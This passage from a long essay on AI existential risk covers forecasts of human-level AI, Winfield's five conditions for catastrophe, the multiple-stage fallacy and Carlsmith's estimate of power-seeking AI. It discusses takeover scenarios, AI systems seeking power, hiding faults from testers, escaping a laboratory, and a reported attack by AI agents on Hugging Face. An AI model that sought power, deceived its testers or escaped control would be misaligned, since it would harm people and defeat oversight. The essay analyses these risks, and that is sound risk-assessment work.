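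Predictions about AI have also been poor. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Experts seem to predict inventions both too early and too late. That is a good reason to distrust "hundreds of years", but Szilard's idea is not evidence that human-level AI is near.

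### Whether anyone will hear an alarm

Experts who cannot predict far ahead when an invention will arrive might still notice when it is close, but Yudkowsky doubts that they will agree about it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks the students in company feared looking foolish. He says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings everybody can leave without embarrassment.

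He argues that nothing will play this part for AGI. Researchers have never agreed on an achievement that would show it was close, and he expects them to keep disagreeing until it is nearly here or has arrived. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, quotes his further claim that people who wait for agreement will, at best, act too late to help much.

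The history of AI mostly supports him about the lack of agreement. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including beating the best players at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. Machines have now done these things, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. They may have been right, since a machine can play excellent chess and do nothing else.

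Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view in 2020. He proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as fully self-driving cars that would come well before human-level AI and leave ample time to prepare. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that many experts expect no such interval. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and hardly anyone has treated them as a signal to start preparing. Etzioni could answer that they work only in areas their makers have prepared, so they are not yet the fully self-driving cars he meant. But if he can reasonably say that when driverless taxis are already in service, this canary is not a very useful warning.

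In 2026 experts disagreed completely about the same events. After a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim nobody had yet verified, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang announced that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Ng, meanwhile, was calling the warnings publicity. Yet even without an agreed alarm, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the industry to pace its development of the most advanced models, according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that no alarm will sound but too pessimistic about what people will do without one, though calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying it out.

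### Whether early work helps

If early safety work were useless, even a person who expects no warning might wait. Yudkowsky answers by pointing to research that people could already do. One of his examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described faults they expected in learning machines, such as a cleaning robot shutting its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better. Developers later used this method to make language models follow instructions. So within about two years of Ng's remark, researchers had done safety work that proved useful on systems nobody had yet built.

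Yudkowsky also cites a more mathematical programme by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, but it has done little to change how companies build AI. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Early work seems to have been most useful where researchers could try their ideas on working machines, which fits Littman's doubt about designing airbags before cars. But nobody knows whether Christiano's method will still work when the machine is much more capable than the person comparing the clips.

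### When to start

Russell's main reply to Ng is about timing. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he says, nobody would wait until 2068. We should start when the time left is no longer than the time the solution needs plus a margin for error, so

latest start = arrival date − time needed − margin

Suppose that making human-level AI safe takes ten years. The table shows the latest that work could start for three possible arrival dates of human-level AI, first with no margin and then with a five-year margin.

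| Arrival | Latest start, no margin | Latest start, five-year margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2020 | 2015 |
| 2042 | 2032 | 2027 |
| 2050 | 2040 | 2035 |

Someone in October 2026 who was certain that dangerous AI would arrive in 2050 could wait about nine more years before starting work, even with the margin. If it will arrive in 2042, work should begin in 2027. If it will arrive in 2030, work should have begun in the year Ng made his remark. By the same rule, Ng would have been right to wait if he had known that dangerous AI was hundreds of years away, unless the solution would also take hundreds of years.

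The asteroid comparison is a poor guide to timing. Astronomers can calculate an orbit and would soon agree on 2069, but for AI we have only a range of possible dates, and it is risky to plan around the middle one. A person who thinks there is an even chance of human-level AI by 2050, and who starts a ten-year project in 2040, has an even chance of finishing late. To cut that to one chance in ten, she must count back ten years from the date by which she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of arrival. The ten years are also a guess. Ng could fairly reply that starting early takes talented people away from present problems. That is a better argument for starting with a small group than for not starting.

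### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions. In July 2026, its AGI question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". For the weaker version, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game. For the stronger version, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, do well on academic questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car. A system might do all of this and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

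The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a higher standard, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. An earlier milestone, the "automated coder", can replace all of an AI company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in November 2025 that he expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. Their forecast dates depend heavily on whether that pace continues.

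*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Taken together, the researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. This 69-year difference suggests that many of them had no settled view. They also answered before most of the recent progress in AI.

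A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its expert panel gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

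If a problem takes ten years to solve and there is no margin, work has to start by 2022 to meet the stronger Metaculus date and by 2040 to meet the institute's date of 2050. But a single survey can produce an equally wide range. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027. Someone who would accept only that much risk of being late should have started in 2017, while someone content to aim for 2047 could wait until 2037. The institute's figures leave about a one in five chance that AGI will not arrive this century, so "hundreds of years" is still possible, but it is no longer safe to plan on.

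### What Ng says now

Ng has largely stopped arguing that it is too early to worry about existential risk. In *Existential Risk?*, a 2023 letter in his newsletter, he wrote that he felt a duty to keep an open mind and would consult people who took the danger seriously. That December he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was about one in ten million, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). This is a claim about how likely the catastrophe is, and it needs a different defence from a claim that the catastrophe is distant. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science".

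Ng now attributes much of the alarm to business interests. In an October 2026 talk, reported in NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he said that companies talk about extinction to get publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to block free models that compete with theirs. Companies do have those incentives, but Russell, a university professor, has no such model to protect. Ng also has a commercial interest in AI, as the founder of DeepLearning.AI, and nobody's motives can settle whether the danger is real.

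Ng also still thinks AI is less capable than people say. NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There* reported that, when asked about jobs at the same event, he said "it just doesn't work that well yet". Yet he no longer says that there is nothing useful to do. After OpenAI's agents attacked the code-hosting company Hugging Face in July, he agreed that there was "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems". He now compares AI with aviation, where engineers made aeroplanes safe by finding and fixing faults over many years. They could do so because, even after the worst crash, there were still investigators to study the wreckage and other aeroplanes to improve.

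## Winfield's five conditions and the multiplication of probabilities

In 2015 Ng's case rested on how far away dangerous AI was. Winfield had a further argument, which would keep some of its force even if human-level AI arrived next year. It rests on the five conditions from his 2014 *Guardian* article, which he later numbered in an essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*:

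1. We succeed in building human-equivalent AI.
2. That AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It then succeeds in improving itself to produce superintelligent AI.
4. The superintelligent AI, accidentally or maliciously, starts to consume resources.
5. We fail to pull the plug.

Winfield wrote that we might well have a problem if all five happened, but he judged the risk improbable, though not impossible. He argued against the first three. He now doubted that robots would be smarter than people even by 2049, and thought the gulf might be even wider than his spaceflight comparison suggested, since physicists at least have candidate designs for a faster-than-light drive. He also thought that an AI as clever as most people would not be clever enough to redesign itself, because it would need to know everything its design team knew and have insights the team had missed. And he expected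 each gain in intelligence to be harder than the last, which would slow any AI improving itself.

Winfield gave no probability for any of the five conditions. He did suggest that research on AI and robots should need ethical approval, as research on people does.

In March 2017 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted the five conditions in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He generalized that every AI doomsday scenario involves a long series of ifs, and that there is no apocalypse if any one of them fails. That is correct whenever all the conditions are necessary, but the number of conditions that could fail doesn't show how likely it is that one will. Most postcards from Lisbon arrive, even though the sender has to find a stamp, someone has to empty the postbox, a machine has to read the address, the plane has to take off and the postman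 has to find the house.

Shermer also appealed to the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it, so the recorded success rate would be zero however great the danger was. Failed predictions of lesser disasters are better evidence, because people would have survived those disasters and written about them. These failures are a good reason to distrust people who predict disaster in general, but they are weak evidence about a particular technology.

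### The chain rule

To find out how likely it is that all the conditions hold, we multiply, as with the rain and the late bus. For three events the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and each further event adds a factor that takes all the earlier ones as given. In Winfield's chain the last factor is the probability that people fail to pull the plug, given that an AI has reached human level, understood itself, made itself superintelligent and begun to consume resources. The chain rule is a theorem. It holds for any events at all and does not assume that they are independent, so a wrong answer can come only from wrong numbers or from a wrong list of events.

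The table gives the product when every factor is the same, for chains of three, five and ten conditions.

| Probability of each condition, given the earlier ones | Three conditions | Five conditions | Ten conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

A person who thinks each of Winfield's five conditions is as likely as not should put the risk at about one in 32. Winfield's word "improbable" fits that figure reasonably well, but few people would call a one-in-32 chance of losing civilisation negligible. If each condition has a probability of 80 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is about one in three, and at 90 per cent each, catastrophe is more likely than not. The risk would fall to the one in ten million that Ng gave the US Senate forum only if each condition had a probability of about 4 per cent, or if one of them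 were extremely improbable by itself. To show that the risk is negligible, a sceptic therefore needs strong evidence against at least one condition, or fairly strong evidence against several, and not just the fact that there are five.

### Nate Silver's six stages of doom

Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of a list of conditions usually get a number that is much too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Silver had correctly called all 50 states in the 2012 presidential election. In August 2015, as Shenk (2016) recalls in *Democracy's Revenge*, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination and described "six stages of doom" that awaited Trump's campaign. At one stage, voters would start to scrutinize the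 candidates. At the last, party leaders might try everything to stop him. Silver gave Trump an even chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5 to the sixth power is 0.0156, or slightly under 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the following July.

Trump's win does not prove that 2 per cent was the wrong figure. Improbable events happen all the time, as the statistician Peter Bruce points out in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*. The figures for the later stages look worse. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the six stages, and even chances at the remaining two would have given him a 25 per cent chance. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, gave him about 75 per cent.

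The programmer Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes the three errors that Yudkowsky finds in estimates like this. The most important is forgetting that each later probability must assume that the earlier stages succeeded. A Trump who had survived months of scrutiny and won several states was a much stronger candidate than the Trump of August 2015. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver imagined the August Trump struggling through the following spring. He adds that people who know the rule still break it, because imagining a surprise changes our minds far less than experiencing one.

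Silver slowly raised his estimate of Trump's chances. It was about 5 per cent a month later, and *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) puts it at 12 or 13 per cent in early January. Nobody had voted yet, so at least four of Silver's stages remained, and an even chance at each of four stages would have given Trump only 6 per cent. Silver must already have rated Trump's chances in the later stages higher than he had in August. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, complained in *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that FiveThirtyEight had retreated "gradually and grudgingly", and blamed a dislike of Trump.

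Silver admitted that the early figures were "subjective odds", as Morris reports. He had not used a formal model because the modern nomination process began only in 1972 and the data were patchy. He also came to think that he should have started at 10 to 12 per cent, a claim that Wang discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). Silver could have reached 12 per cent with the same method by giving each of the six stages a 70 per cent chance. Raising the chance at each stage from 50 to 70 per cent makes the result more than seven times as large.

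The next error Yudkowsky describes is overlooking other routes to the same outcome, which make some of the stages unnecessary. He didn't think this error had mattered much in Silver's case.

The remaining error is to give every stage a middling probability. People are reluctant to say 97 per cent or 2 per cent about anything uncertain, and so, as Yudkowsky says, with enough stages "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". He thinks a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to keep adding stages. Bruce similarly complains that Silver's choice of six stages was arbitrary. With four he would have had 6 per cent, and with seven less than 1 per cent. Winfield's list has the same weakness. It includes self-understanding only because Winfield thinks an AI would need it to improve itself. Someone who gives 50 per cent to "the AI improves itself to superintelligence"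 has already allowed for the chance that it never understands itself well enough. If she then adds self-understanding as a separate condition at 50 per cent, she halves her estimate of the risk without learning anything. To split the original 50 per cent into two equal steps, she would have to give each about 71 per cent.

### When conditions hold or fail together

Invented numbers show how much harm it can do to ignore the earlier stages. Suppose we do not know whether intelligence is easy to engineer and hard to control. With probability 0.3 we live in a dangerous world, where each of Winfield's conditions has a 0.9 chance of holding. Otherwise we live in a safe world, where each has a 0.3 chance. Once we know which world we are in, the conditions are independent. If somebody asks us about any one condition, the right answer is

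0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

and multiplying five of these answers together gives 0.48⁵ = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent. But the probability that all five conditions hold is

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.3⁵ = 0.177 + 0.002 = 0.179

or 17.9 per cent, seven times as much. Each of the five answers was right. The mistake was to multiply them as if we would learn nothing along the way, when every condition that holds is evidence that we live in the dangerous world. The next table follows the chain as its conditions come true one after another.

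| Condition | Probability by itself | Probability given all the earlier ones | Chance that we are in the dangerous world once it has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| Self-understanding | 48% | 64% | 79% |
| Self-improvement | 48% | 78% | 92% |
| Consuming resources | 48% | 85% | 97% |
| Failure to pull the plug | 48% | 88% | 99% |

A person who made this calculation would be 70 per cent confident that the world was safe, but almost all of her 17.9 per cent estimate would come from the chance that she was wrong.

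Winfield's own doubts are connected in this way. He thinks human-level AI is remote because engineers would first need whole new theories of intelligence, and that an AI would struggle to redesign itself because the design would be so hard to understand. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 without a new theory, Winfield would have overestimated how much understanding the work takes, and he should then be less sure that a lack of understanding would hold the AI back. He would also have reason to listen to the people who had expected human-level AI by then, some of whom also expect the later conditions to hold. That adjustment is hard to make in 2026, when the surprise has not happened.

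One condition can also make another less likely, as Bruce says of stages in a campaign. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI starts seizing power stations, and a 50 per cent chance overall that people fail to switch it off. If the seizures alarmed everyone, the chance of failure after them might be only 20 per cent. The probability of both would then be 10 per cent, and multiplying the two overall figures would exaggerate it to 25 per cent. Ignoring the connections between conditions can therefore make an estimate too high or too low. Silver's was too low because a candidate's success at one stage usually helps him at the next. Whether AI risk is like that depends on the particular conditions.

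### Which conditions a catastrophe needs

Winfield's model is conjunctive. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the term, the disaster happens only if all the conditions hold, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough, and the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has modelled the risk from power-seeking AI conjunctively, with six conditions, and Soares has modelled the risk from AGI disjunctively. Both are simplifications, because most disasters have a mixed form such as

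D = (C₁ and C₂) or C₃

where the disaster D happens if the first two conditions hold together or if the third holds alone. Multiplying along a single chain gives the probability of that chain. It gives the probability of the disaster only if there is no other way for the disaster to happen.

Full self-understanding looks the least necessary of Winfield's five conditions, judging by his own essay. He discusses making human-level AI by artificial evolution, in which a computer varies and selects simulated creatures over many generations. He says the attraction is that engineers would not have to understand how intelligence works, but he objects that the process would take too much energy. He estimates that simulating and testing a single creature with a brain as complex as ours might take 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Evolution would need many creatures, generations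 and fresh starts. If these multiplied the energy needed by a million, which he calls very optimistic, the total would be 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of humanity's energy use. So Winfield accepts that trial and error could in principle produce intelligence that nobody understands, but doubts that we could supply the energy. An AI that improved its successors by trial and error would not need to understand itself fully either, though the energy required might still stop it.

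A catastrophe may not need an intelligence explosion. For most of AI's history, human researchers have made every improvement to it, and they might continue until they had built a superintelligence themselves. The system would then not need to be able to understand or improve itself. Without those two conditions, three of Winfield's five remain, and if each has a probability of 50 per cent, the combined probability is 12.5 per cent instead of about 3 per cent.

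But a sceptic can fairly object that removing a condition from the list can lower the probabilities of those that remain. If AI improved slowly, the people building it would have more time to notice that something was wrong. And if the AI were only about as capable as a person, it would be easier to switch off than the superintelligence in Winfield's argument.

Misuse does not require superintelligence, so it depends on fewer of Winfield's conditions. If a group released a pathogen that it had designed with AI, shutting down the AI afterwards would not stop the pathogen from spreading. Such a catastrophe has its own conditions, since the group must want to kill on that scale, find the equipment, make a pathogen that spreads widely enough and get past every attempt to contain it. These differ from Winfield's, so even strong evidence against an intelligence explosion would do little to lower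 the probability of misuse.

Loss of control could also come gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another, until a modest shock starts a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. She illustrates it with a story set in 2040, in which several problems make one another worse. Propaganda made with AI has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before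 2025.

Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where individual emissions seem minor but together do great damage. The process doesn't require superintelligence, and it is unclear what pulling the plug would mean when the trouble comes from thousands of systems people rely on every day. Both points also apply to the passive loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report* describes.

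The story in *Two Types* makes the accumulative route easier to imagine but does not show that it is probable. That route also requires two conditions to hold together. The disruptions must reinforce one another faster than people can repair the damage, and the collapse must then be permanent. The second condition is demanding, since Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, and Germany and Japan recovered from the ruin of 1945.

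Even so, extra routes can add up. Suppose that Winfield's chain has a probability of 3 per cent, and that misuse and gradual collapse have 5 per cent each and are independent of it and of each other. The chance of escaping all three is

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.875

so the chance that at least one of them happens is about 12 per cent, four times the figure for Winfield's chain alone. Of course the 5 per cents are invented. If the extra routes had a probability of one in a million each, the total would hardly change, so a risk researcher who points to another route still has to give some reason to think it likely.

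### In defence of estimating in stages

Yudkowsky concludes from this that nobody should estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Kaufman disagrees, and he had a personal reason to reply, because Yudkowsky had called one of his estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had used the method to estimate his chances with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

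Kaufman answered each charge. He said he had made each probability conditional on everything before it going well, so his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had considered other routes to revival but left them out because he expected any revival to come from scanning the brain and simulating it, and put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body below 0.1 per cent. He also denied having looked for a low number, saying that he wanted cryonics to work, had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have kept to it.

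He also conceded that it is hard to think as one would after a series of surprises, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. In his first version, he had listed so many kinds of "other" problem that they added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. His reply shows that a careful person can avoid most of Yudkowsky's errors, though it may take a second attempt.

Kaufman's best example of the method working is the conversion funnel, which companies use to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's site, 200 of them put something in the basket, 100 of those go to the payment page and 80 of those pay. The shop multiplies 0.2 by 0.5 by 0.8 and gets 0.08, so it can expect about 80 sales from the next thousand visitors. Kaufman says that such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate directly. They work partly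 because the shop measures each step only among people who completed the one before. Its figures are therefore already conditional, and nobody has to imagine how an unexpected result at one step would change their estimate of the next. The funnel shows that multiplying stages can work well with good data, but nobody has such data on civilisations developing superintelligence, so an estimate of existential risk depends on judgement at every step.

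Kaufman was also right to ask for more examples. Yudkowsky had offered two, both chosen because they went wrong, or seemed to, so they cannot show how often the method fails. But guessing one overall number instead hides where people disagree. If Winfield gives self-improvement a 5 per cent probability and a risk researcher gives it 80, it helps both of them to know that they should be arguing about self-improvement.

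Yudkowsky had warned years earlier about a well-known error in the opposite direction, the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a description more convincing but less likely to be true. In 2006 he posted part of a draft book chapter on judging global risks to a mailing list, where Loosemore (2006) quoted it in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. The passage describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, most chose the feminist bank teller. That answer cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

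Readers can make the same mistake with stories about AI. They may find it easier to believe that an AI will escape from a laboratory, copy itself across the internet and pay somebody to make a virus than to believe only that an AI will escape, though the longer story cannot be more probable. Counting the conditions in a story, as Winfield and Shermer do, is a good remedy for anyone who believes in a catastrophe because somebody described it well. It is a weaker answer to someone who believes that things could go wrong in many ways, without insisting on any particular one.

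People who hold that view can commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, by multiplying the conditions for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers learn to align superintelligent AI, every leading company uses what they learn, no government cuts corners, no thief steals a dangerous system and no owner of one decides to commit mass murder. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being met, multiplying the five gives a 3 per cent chance of survival. Yudkowsky's objections to Silver apply here too. People competent enough to meet one condition are more likely to meet the others. Some conditions may not be necessary, because a company with a safe and powerful system might contain somebody else's reckless one. And an estimate of 50 per cent may mean only that the person giving it has no idea. A disjunctive argument like Soares's need not make these mistakes, but it needs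 reasons to think each danger is serious.

Anyone who estimates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several conditions can check the result by doing the same for survival, since the two results must add up to 100 per cent. A person who gives 50 per cent to each of Winfield's five conditions, and to each of five conditions for survival, gets about 3 per cent both times, which leaves about 94 per cent unaccounted for.

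## Two estimates built from a chain of conditions

Winfield never put numbers on his conditions, but others have done so for similar lists. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5 per cent in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, estimated it at 2.6 per cent in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Neither man thinks the risk is negligible. Their estimates still bear on the sceptics' case, because both men multiplied the probabilities of a chain of conditions, the method implied by Winfield's argument, and critics of each estimate said that this made the danger look too small.

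### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how likely it is that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. In the table, each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column gives the running product.

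| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
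| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of this estimate's premises involves an intelligence explosion or a machine that understands its own design, so Winfield's doubts about self-improvement have little bearing on it. The estimate also leaves out misuse.

The 65 per cent for feasibility comes from forecasts of AI progress that Carlsmith does not defend in the report, and he encourages readers to substitute their own. He gives incentives 80 per cent because planning seems useful for so many jobs. The other 20 per cent covers the chance that collections of narrow programs will do those jobs just as well.

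He found alignment much harder to judge. He expects building a system that would not seek power under any circumstances to be very difficult, but a company only needs one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet, and the company has some control over those. Ordinary testing should reveal many faults before release, and a company that fears lawsuits will not want to release a system it distrusts. But a system might hide its faults from its testers, or a reckless company might release it anyway. He settled on 40 per cent.

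If alignment turns out that way, he puts the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 65 per cent. He goes no higher because smaller accidents would probably have come first, and people might have learnt from them. A trillion dollars is about the damage done by six Hurricane Katrinas, a long way from the end of human power, so he gives only a 40 per cent chance that disempowerment would follow.

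In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He did not give new figures for the premises, but small increases are enough to double the product. If the first five figures rise from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40 per cent to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46, the total goes from 5.1 to 10.4 per cent. In 2021 he had found that the total could range from about 1 to 40 per cent, depending on whether he used low or high figures for the premises, and that his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. The 5 per cent estimate is therefore not very reliable. But the bottom of the range is about 1 per cent, and someone who calls the risk negligible presumably has a much smaller number in mind.

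He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to guard against it. He restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. He also reworded the premises to describe things going well, and got about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He admits that these checks are weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. But he fairly points out that long lists have an advantage, since someone who forecasts the conclusion directly may not notice how many things it requires.

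He thought his estimate could be too low or too high. The catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if somebody built an APS system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But the story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future like this one are usually wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with people who already worried about AI.

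### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft of the report, and twelve of them let it publish their figures. Their estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from 0.00002 per cent (one in five million) to more than 77 per cent, with a median of about 3 per cent. The table shows the figures from six of the twelve beside Carlsmith's, with the premises in the same order as before.

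| | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment harder | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
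| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The philosopher Wallace and the engineer both estimated the risk at 2 per cent, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but thought the outlook would be poor if they did. The engineer thought such systems were almost certain to be feasible, but trusted people to correct the faults before they caused a trillion dollars of damage. If APS systems do become feasible, the risk is 17 per cent on Wallace's figures and 2.5 per cent on the engineer's. After the progress of the past few years, Wallace's 10 per cent looks low, which makes his total less reassuring because it depended so heavily on that figure.

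Thorstad, another philosopher, gave by far the lowest complete estimate, and almost all of the difference comes from two premises, alignment and disempowerment. If he had put both at 40 per cent, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been 0.7 per cent, more than 30,000 times as high. He was sceptical that people could lose power permanently, and he wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. It is reasonable to want one, but the lack of a good argument for a claim is only a reason to doubt it, and a probability as low as one in a thousand requires more than doubt.

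At the other end, Kokotajlo gave an overall risk of 65 per cent rather than the 44 per cent his own figures multiply to. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought we could fail to get a useful warning in many ways. Lifland had a related complaint, that listing steps towards catastrophe encourages people to ask how we might avoid each one, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. Reaching that state is harder, since one careful company would not be enough.

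A writer on LessWrong looked for signs that a single outlook lay behind each reviewer's six figures. Six premises make 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the correlation was positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. If the direction of each correlation were decided by an independent coin toss, at least 13 of the 15 would be positive only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But the writer told readers to put almost no trust in this result, because the 15 correlations all come from the same few people and so are not independent. The writer had also left out one reviewer and relied on assumptions to split Soares's three figures into six, and questioned whether the result would have gone into the post if it had pointed the other way.

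A reliable correlation across reviewers would suggest that people answer all six questions from a general sense of how the world works, for example that strong incentives usually outweigh caution. It would not prove that the events themselves are correlated. The LessWrong writer thinks people rarely allow for this general sense when they condition on the earlier premises, and that estimates like these therefore usually come out too low.

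### Soares's objection

Yudkowsky's co-author, Soares, gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and agreed with its conclusion, but thought the risk was far greater than 5 per cent. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail at alignment even if it were not especially hard. He also doubted that there would be a trillion-dollar accident that people survive and learn from. An AI would have to be capable enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to stop it afterwards, and he thought that range of abilities was narrow.

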